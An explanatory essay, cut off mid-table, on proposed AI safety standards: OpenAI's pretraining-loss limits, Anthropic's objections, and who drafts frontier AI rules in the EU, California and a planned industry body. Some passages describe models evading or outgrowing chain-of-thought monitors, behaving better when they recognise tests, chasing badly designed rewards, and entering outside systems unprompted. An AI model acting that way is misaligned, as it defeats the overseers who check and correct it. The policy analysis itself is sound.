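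Before the current dispute, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed studying models' abilities by their pretraining loss instead of their size or training compute, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They did so partly because smaller models had shown abilities that researchers once thought only large ones had.

### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He wants them to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The standard would name a concrete milestone for each limit.

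Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. He expects the main auditing methods to become less reliable as loss falls, and he expects models to notice more often that they are being tested.

Loss has practical advantages for this purpose. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models reach top marks on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

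Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures that OpenAI published with the proposal. The figures cover 13 models, all measured on the same private text from OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss fell by only about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732.

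Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months at the new rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the old rate. Developers who want a limit in that range therefore have very little time to agree on it, although the new trend was measured over less than a year and may not last.

Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger begins, but it could still be useful because developers would have to stop and examine their models before going further.

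A week after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked the leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

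### Why the published figures cannot be compared

Anthropic responded with its own figures when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve from Claude 1 onwards in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account by 机器之心, gives the values as 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, and 0.225 for a model it uses only internally.

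Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different texts and in different units, so one limit can't be applied fairly to both companies' figures. A limit of 0.70 would have banned Claude 1, although Anthropic's early models were not far ahead of OpenAI's latest. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Both curves fall faster in 2026.

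Part of the problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. One company splits the passage into 130 tokens and reports a loss of 0.92 per token, while the other splits it into 180 and reports 0.67. A common limit that barred losses below 0.70 per token would stop only the second company's model. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make its models appear closer to any limit.

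Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem. Companies would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on. Without both, outsiders can't tell which company a given limit would stop first, and neither company can know what it would be agreeing to.

Comparisons within one company can also mislead. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact, because recent models have trained more on code and OpenAI measured loss on code.

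### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses what a model learns through reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so researchers can compare two models that did not take all the same tests.

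| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was clearly more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

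The two measures have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the index to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss showed little of this acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in the index.

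METR suggests that the gap between OpenAI models' loss and test scores may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which would affect the scores but not the loss (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it checked less thoroughly than its usual reports.

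Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, particularly since the clearest cases are OpenAI's own models. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, because he wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The companies still disagree about how heavily loss should count among those measurements.

### How a company could game a loss limit

Companies usually want high scores on tests, so testers try to stop them from training on the answers. A limit on how low a model's loss can go would reverse that incentive, because a company near the limit would want its model to predict the test text badly. Kaplan argues that this would hardly hurt the company, since no customer pays for low pretraining loss.

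He lists several methods that need not weaken the finished model. A developer could change how quickly it shrinks the learning steps at the end of pretraining. It could train the model partly on a different objective, or leave it unfamiliar with the format of the test text. It could also move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. If the test text were code, for instance, the developer could leave one programming language out of pretraining and teach it later.

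Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, and −ln(0) is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. It could still be as capable as any other model. An inspector would notice this at once, but might not recognise an unusual training schedule as a trick.

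Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to game, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. This argument is convincing for models on sale, but less so for a model that a company uses only for its own research, since no customer would notice if the company gave testers a weaker version than its staff used.

### Whether a limit would make training more dangerous

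A company that reached a limit on loss could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects companies would take smaller pretrained models and train them much harder in this second stage, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with rewards. If a reward is badly designed, intensive training can teach the model to pursue the reward instead of doing what people want.

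As evidence, he published the results of an automated audit of four models that went through the second stage together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The score fell as the pretrained model became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, so it may have behaved better because it knew it was being tested. The comparison varies the strength of the pretrained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning. It suggests that stronger pretrained models are easier to align, but it does not show how much harm would come from the extra reinforcement learning under a limit.

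OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought would miss more of what the model does as its loss falls, because it has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without a chain of thought. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts these findings and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models could. But he argues that stronger pretraining also produces better monitors, and that limiting only pretraining would be the greater risk. Neither company has published a test that settles the disagreement.

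*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Anthropic's further concern that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways of training. When the limit was lifted, they might advance in one large step instead of several small ones, giving safety researchers less chance to study the stages in between.

### How much a limit could slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue if loss stopped falling. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model and corrected it for differences in how companies divide text into tokens. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's capability score from this loss and the model's release date. The formula explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

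At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year (90 per cent interval 11.6 to 14.9). Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52 per cent as fast as overall progress (interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the result holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

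A gain of 20 points, for example, would take about 35 months instead of 18. The extra 17 months are about what Amodei hopes to gain from pacing, but the limit would cause that much delay only if companies did not respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. They almost certainly would, which is why Ivanov describes halving as the most a limit could achieve.

He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially once a limit has left companies with no other way to improve. He also left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on his machine. Looking at only one company's models changed the estimate more than his other checks did, though 52 per cent stayed within the margin of error each time. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code, which is some evidence against Ord's explanation of OpenAI's curve.

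Ivanov's estimate is based on only nineteen models, and he observed what happened without a limit, not what companies do under one. Still, his estimate makes it hard to argue that a limit on loss would stop progress, or that reinforcement learning would make such a limit pointless.

### The set of measures Anthropic prefers

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures:

- a capability index such as Epoch's, which developers would calculate after all training is complete;
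- tests of whether a model can escape the monitors that watch it;
- a record of how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work people still take part in.

He also supports a waiting period. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for research on AI capabilities, so that evaluators could test it first. Anthropic has separately delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its weights.

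Using several measures helps only if the rule specifies how to combine them. Suppose a rule applied to OpenAI's models whenever the loss was below 0.89 or the capability score was above 140. It would cover GPT-4.5 because of its loss, and o1 and o3 because of their scores, but not GPT-4o. If the rule required both conditions, it would cover none of the four. An "or" rule sometimes covers a model that is not yet dangerous, such as GPT-4.5, but that is acceptable if the rule triggers more testing rather than an automatic ban.

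A capability index has weaknesses too. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public, so even these scores are not strictly comparable. Tests are also becoming too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly every problem in a test, its score shows only a minimum level of ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this threatens company safety frameworks, which justify releases partly by showing that a model's risk is below some level. It suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved yet.

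### Measuring the pace inside companies

Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic had proposed other measures in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power among uses. Anthropic also published its own results and wants outside evaluators to monitor them.

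These measures are better than any single model's score for tracking the danger that people could lose control of AI development if AI designs its successors with little human involvement. That could happen however each model performs on a test. But companies would have to count AI and human work in the same way. If an agent writes an experiment's code and a researcher spends five minutes approving it, one company could record the work as done by AI and another as done by a person.

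Counting computing power raises a similar problem. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They note that counting everything a company does as capabilities work would be easy to apply and hard to game, but would also restrict safety research. They therefore exclude some kinds of work, but when in doubt they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress.

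The evidence for such measures is also hard to publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate, and METR could say where the removals affected its findings, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

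### The measures compared

None of the proposed measures passes all four tests:

| Measure | Tracks danger | Comparable between companies | Hard to game | Checkable without exposing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Partly; misses reinforcement learning | Only with a shared text and unit | No; a worse score costs little | Yes, if an evaluator reports only pass or fail |
| Capability index | Fairly well for general ability, less for particular harms | If testers use the same settings | Fairly, for models on sale | Mostly; evaluators need access to unreleased models |
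| Training compute | Poorly, and less well over time | Yes | Partly; better methods need less compute | Yes, from records of chip use |
| Capability thresholds | Best for the harm they name | Not with today's wordings | Partly; weak testing hides abilities | Partly; some test questions are dangerous |
| AI's share of AI research | Well for loss of control, poorly for misuse | No; companies count differently | No, without a strict definition | With difficulty; much of the evidence is confidential |

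Training compute is a practical measure for administrators, but it does badly on the most important criterion, which is how well it tracks a model's capability. Fixed compute thresholds become outdated, and they can also miss leading models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, revealed in December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. Some of these were the most capable models available at the time. Kaplan adds that a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

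New York's law uses the same threshold as California's, 10²⁶ operations. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover more of its own models. This counts in its favour, since the company would take on duties it could otherwise avoid.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws relied too heavily on the idea that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models, and McCandlish's disclosure confirms that they did. The paper also cited signs that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but the steep fall in loss during 2026 contradicted them.

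### Two wordings for one biological risk

A capability threshold is defined by the harm itself, so it tracks danger more directly than the other measures, but it is hard to word. The thresholds below are Anthropic's and OpenAI's for weapons help to people without expert knowledge, from the versions that METR compared in December 2025. OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | OpenAI, "High" |
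|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| What they can then do | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a known threat |
| Which weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical |
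| Compared with what | The threshold names no baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |

A model can easily trigger one of these thresholds and not the other, even though they read like the same rule. A model that helps a science graduate make a known biological agent but not spread it meets OpenAI's description, but Anthropic could argue that its threshold also requires help with deploying the agent. If a model helps someone build a radiological weapon, only Anthropic's threshold applies.

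The baseline can matter even more. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. Suppose that 10 per cent succeed with the tools of 2021, 25 per cent with everything available today and 30 per cent with the new model. Compared with 2021, the model triples the success rate, and OpenAI would have to treat this as serious. A company that used today's tools as its baseline would find a rise of only five percentage points and could honestly conclude that the model made little difference.

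If the baseline moves with each release, ten successive models could each add five points without any of them crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it can also hold back a model that gives criminals nothing they can't already get elsewhere. A common rule could compare a model with the fixed baseline to decide when safeguards are necessary, and with today's tools to decide whether a company must withhold it.

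The size of the trial matters as well. With 20 people in each group, a rise from 25 to 40 per cent is about as large as the statistical error, so the result could easily be chance. With 200 in each group, the same rise is more than three times the error. A common threshold could be worded like this invented clause:

> A model reaches the threshold if, in a trial with at least 200 science graduates in each group, the completion rate for the simulated task is at least 10 percentage points higher among those using the model than among those using the tools of 2021. If the developer has not completed the trial before release, the model counts as having reached the threshold.

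The clause replaces "significant" and "meaningful" with a number that two companies would read the same way. They could still argue about whether the simulated task resembles a real attack, but they would do so before the test rather than after seeing the result. A trial with 400 people is expensive and slow, so developers could reserve it for models that cross an agreed threshold for loss or a capability index.

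## Who drafts the standard: companies, academics, lawyers and officials

Someone has to choose the numbers in a clause like that one, such as the 200 graduates and the 10 percentage points. The people who draft safety rules need one another's knowledge, and none of them is neutral. A biologist who works for a developer has seen how earlier models did in such trials, and may also know that a 15-point threshold would let the next model through. A university statistician can tell whether 200 people are enough, but has probably never used the model.

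### What each group knows and wants

Companies know the most about the models. They hold unpublished test results, and they know which safeguards are cheap and which annoy customers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) observe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the expertise to test frontier models properly has increasingly moved into the private sector. But a company gains when a rule requires what it already does, and it can argue for such a rule sincerely, since engineers who have spent two years building filters, for example, tend to believe in them.

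Academics know how to design a trial, and they can publish an unwelcome result without losing customers. But they depend on companies for access to models. Companies grant it at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, so a researcher who wants to see the next model has a reason not to embarrass its developer. Some academics also accept industry grants or hope for an industry job. Declaring these interests helps a little. Guaranteeing access in the rule itself would help more, because researchers would not have to please developers to get it.

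Lawyers turn an aim into words that a court can apply. They ask who must act, by when and on what evidence. A lawyer who works for a developer also tries to limit what the client can be blamed for, perhaps by adding "knowingly" or "material", or by confining a duty to released models. Each qualifier may be reasonable by itself, but together they can exclude most incidents. If five qualifiers in a reporting rule each independently excluded a quarter of incidents, developers would have to report fewer than a quarter of them.

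Officials can make a rule compulsory, and they have knowledge that companies lack, such as classified intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon. But they have fewer specialists. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the American government lacks the model access, testing methods and staff to evaluate frontier AI alone. Officials who rely on companies to explain a problem may come to see it as the companies do.

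Civil society groups speak for people who would bear the harm but have no product to sell. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Civil society groups have small staffs and disagree about whether to put present harms or future catastrophes first. Some also write technical drafts that companies later borrow.

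### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for Congress published on 2 June, shows what a company's knowledge adds to a draft and where its interests affect the wording. OpenAI wants Congress to put the duties that California, New York and Illinois have in common into one federal law that overrides state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Developers would test for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report incidents, protect model weights and whistleblowers, and hire an outside auditor every year. Once the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough experts, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release.

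Parts of the blueprint go against OpenAI's commercial interest. It opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harm. It also calls for outside assessors to regularly examine powerful models that companies use only internally, and how much AI is speeding up its own development. Legislators might easily have missed both topics, since customers don't see this work.

OpenAI is much less demanding where a rule could stop a release. It wants CAISI to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", which rules out the power that Anthropic wants an agency to have. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if CAISI could finish eight evaluations a quarter but received twelve models, developers could release the remaining four before their evaluations were complete without breaking any rule.

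Khan worries mainly that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while the tests, definitions and certified assessors meant to replace them may take years. In the meantime, developers would have no working state or federal law to follow. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until CAISI is ready to supervise its federal replacement.

Khan also finds a gap in the reporting duties. The developer would write its framework, report on how it applied it, and decide what to remove from the report as a trade secret. The yearly audit would check whether the company followed its own framework, but not whether the public report was complete. Khan would have companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator. She adds that, with only about five leading developers to assess, a government team might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

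### The European code: academics hold the pen

The European Commission gave the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI to outside experts. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments joined the process when it opened in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, chaired or co-chaired four working groups or served as vice-chairs:

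- Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, led the group on transparency and copyright.
- Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, led the group on assessing severe risks.
- Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards.
- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford, led the group on how companies manage risk internally.

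The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. The first was an outline with open questions for the participants. The third had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to the most powerful models. The final version, published on 10 July 2025, had 12 commitments, 10 of them in its chapter on safety and security. It came more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the AI Act's duties took effect, which left companies little time to study it.

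The list of risks also changed. The first draft would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale discrimination along with dangers such as cyberattacks, but the third made assessing discrimination optional. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a set of sample clauses based mainly on the code, reflects this change. Under it, a developer always analyses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer also reviews threats to fundamental rights, but decides which to study further. The shorter list is easier to test against, and it was a defeat for the civil society groups that wanted discrimination on it.

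Companies had better access to the chairs than other participants did. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and in April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about this privilege. The chairs had good reason to ask developers what was technically possible, but they could have addressed the complaint by publishing what the companies told them and letting others respond.

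Although the code had independent chairs, it lets signatories define their own risk tiers, including the numbers that are hardest to set. METR therefore had to supply its own example of a dangerous level of hacking ability: a model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warns that its sample may not fully comply with the code, and it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

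The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

The Commission and the member states have judged the code adequate, so following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must show this in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. This arrangement helps drafters who fear that companies will refuse to sign, because a company that rejects the experts' text must still comply with the Act.

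### California: from a veto to a statute

California's politicians kept control of the text of AI safety legislation but asked experts what it should aim for. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), the bill would have banned certain releases, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then asked specialists, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for "workable guardrails".

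In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which drew on experiments, modelling and the history of other technologies, and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Wiener already had a narrower bill before the legislature, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and Newsom signed the bill in September. Less than a year after the veto, the experts had given the governor and the senator a position that both could accept.

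SB 53 dropped most of what made SB 1047 strict. Stanford Law School concludes that SB 53 requires only a "disclosure of intentions", while managing catastrophic risk requires proven abilities and verified compliance. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this approach, arguing that nobody has yet agreed on how to define dangerous behaviour. That argument explains why legislators left detailed test procedures out of the law, but not why they also dropped compulsory audits, which would have made the companies' disclosures more reliable.

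Drafting continued after Newsom signed the bill. In a November 2026 Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues advised California on which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to build up its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Officials will settle many of these questions in guidance and letters to companies, which far fewer people read than a bill.

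Here too, the drafters come from the small circle that CSIS described. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Carnegie writer who joined Anthropic, had also helped lead the 2025 expert group. Michael Chen, another Carnegie writer, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair for the European code. For little money, a state could hire a few specialists who had no part in the earlier texts to review each draft.

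### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Companies would draft the standard under the planned Standards Authority. The idea comes from an essay published on 14 July by the head of Google DeepMind, who expects AI with all human cognitive abilities within a few years. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, 2026) proposes an American body that could screen the most advanced models and, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. Developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models "would be required to pass" them before release in the United States, in Hassabis's words as quoted by SiliconANGLE.

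Rivals including Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the proposal, Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. The White House considered a version supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets, but the draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and others objected. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead by themselves, and by late September they were planning a body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

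李 reports that the new body would have four main tasks: supporting third-party testing before release, writing rules for reporting incidents, spelling out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The working group has not agreed whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing. Some members think CAISI has too few resources, but a second tester could duplicate its work or let companies choose the easier examiner.

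The Authority would also decide which models count as "frontier" and need evaluation, and therefore which companies bear the cost. The founders have not settled who can become a member either.

The working group has discussed Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, for scientific adviser. Its candidates for chief executive or chair include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list. Barnes and Christiano both know the subject well, but both would have conflicts of interest to manage. METR evaluates developers' models, so Barnes could help set the terms on which her own organisation gets certified. Christiano would be writing rules for OpenAI, whose parent foundation he helps govern.

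As of early December, the founders had not announced a launch or a chief executive. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by founding yet another organisation. The Authority could address that suspicion by publishing a first standard with a date by which its three founders will comply.

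### How far the comparison with FINRA holds

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit. FINRA writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, licenses them and watches the markets for manipulation, and it is funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Developers like the example because it shows that an industry can fund its own supervision and staff it with people who understand the business.

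But FINRA works under a public authority. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, and FINRA can fine a member, suspend it or expel it. An expelled firm can no longer do that business. The AI plan has none of this so far:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
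| Public supervisor | SEC | Government; the SEC in the White House version | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Testing voluntary at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry | Includes independent experts and open-source developers | Not announced |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once tests are compulsory | Not set out |

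The founders could copy FINRA's board, but they cannot give themselves a supervisor or legal powers. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) notes that the SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. That authority concerns securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before any agency could do the same for AI. Until then, the Authority's strongest penalties would be to say publicly that a member had failed or to expel it from a voluntary body.

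FINRA's task is also easier, because an examiner can check whether a broker kept clients' money in a separate account. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled, and that a certificate is weak evidence about a system that changes afterwards. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Even FINRA's majority of public governors does not fully protect it from industry influence, since those governors' interests can shift towards the industry's over time.

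Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work by who pays for it. Only neutral funders would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies would pay for the tools that all evaluators use. The Authority, as planned, would let three developers create the body that defines the terms, which is the work Nguyen and colleagues most want to keep free of industry money.

### The charge that incumbents write the barriers

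Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules. In remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he says the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests ...".

Compliance costs partly support his charge. Suppose testing, auditing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one that takes in $200 million. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. Incumbents can also create a barrier through definitions, for instance by requiring a safeguard that works only on a company's own servers, which no open-weight developer could provide.

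Supporters reply that the rules would cover only the most capable models, so they would never apply to most start-ups. Hassabis would also give independent experts and the open-source community seats on the board. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to test it. This reply is fairly convincing where training needs a lot of computing power. But it fails for the developer that most needs testing, a small one that reaches a dangerous capability cheaply.

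Drafters can make the test more affordable for small developers without weakening it. They can charge fees in proportion to revenue and let small developers use a publicly funded evaluator. They can also specify the required result, such as resistance to a certain attack, and let developers choose the method. If the founders rejected all of these changes, Gomez's accusation would look much stronger.

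### From a scientist's aim to a lawyer's clause

These groups can change a rule between the first idea and the final text. For example, a scientist drafting a rule on incident reporting might start with the aim that when a model does something dangerous that nobody intended, other developers should hear about it in time to prevent a repeat.

With a similar aim, California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. But under the law's definition, the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might not qualify. OpenAI's blueprint covers dangerous behaviour and stolen weights without mentioning injury, but only for "deployed models", which could exclude an incident during testing. Khan adds that OpenAI leaves "critical safety incident"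 undefined, and that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

California's law also fails to meet the second half of the scientist's aim. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as possible recipients of the reports, but not other developers. The reports are also exempt from public records requests.

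A clause closer to the original aim could read as follows, with each drafting choice marked by a letter:

> A developer must report to the Office within 72 hours (A) after any member of its staff has good reason to believe (B) that one of its models, released or not (C), has entered an outside computer system without permission and without being told to (D). This applies whether or not anyone suffered harm (E). Within seven days, the Office will send other developers the technical details they need to prevent a repeat, leaving out trade secrets and the company's name (F). Nobody may use the report itself as evidence against the developer in a civil claim (G).

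| Choice | Main alternative | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A. 72 hours | 15 days | A flaw may affect several companies at once |
| B. Any member of staff | Senior management | Managers cannot delay the deadline by not asking |
| C. Released or not | Deployed models only | Companies use powerful models before release |
| D. Successful entry | Every attempt | The Office could not read a report on every attempt |
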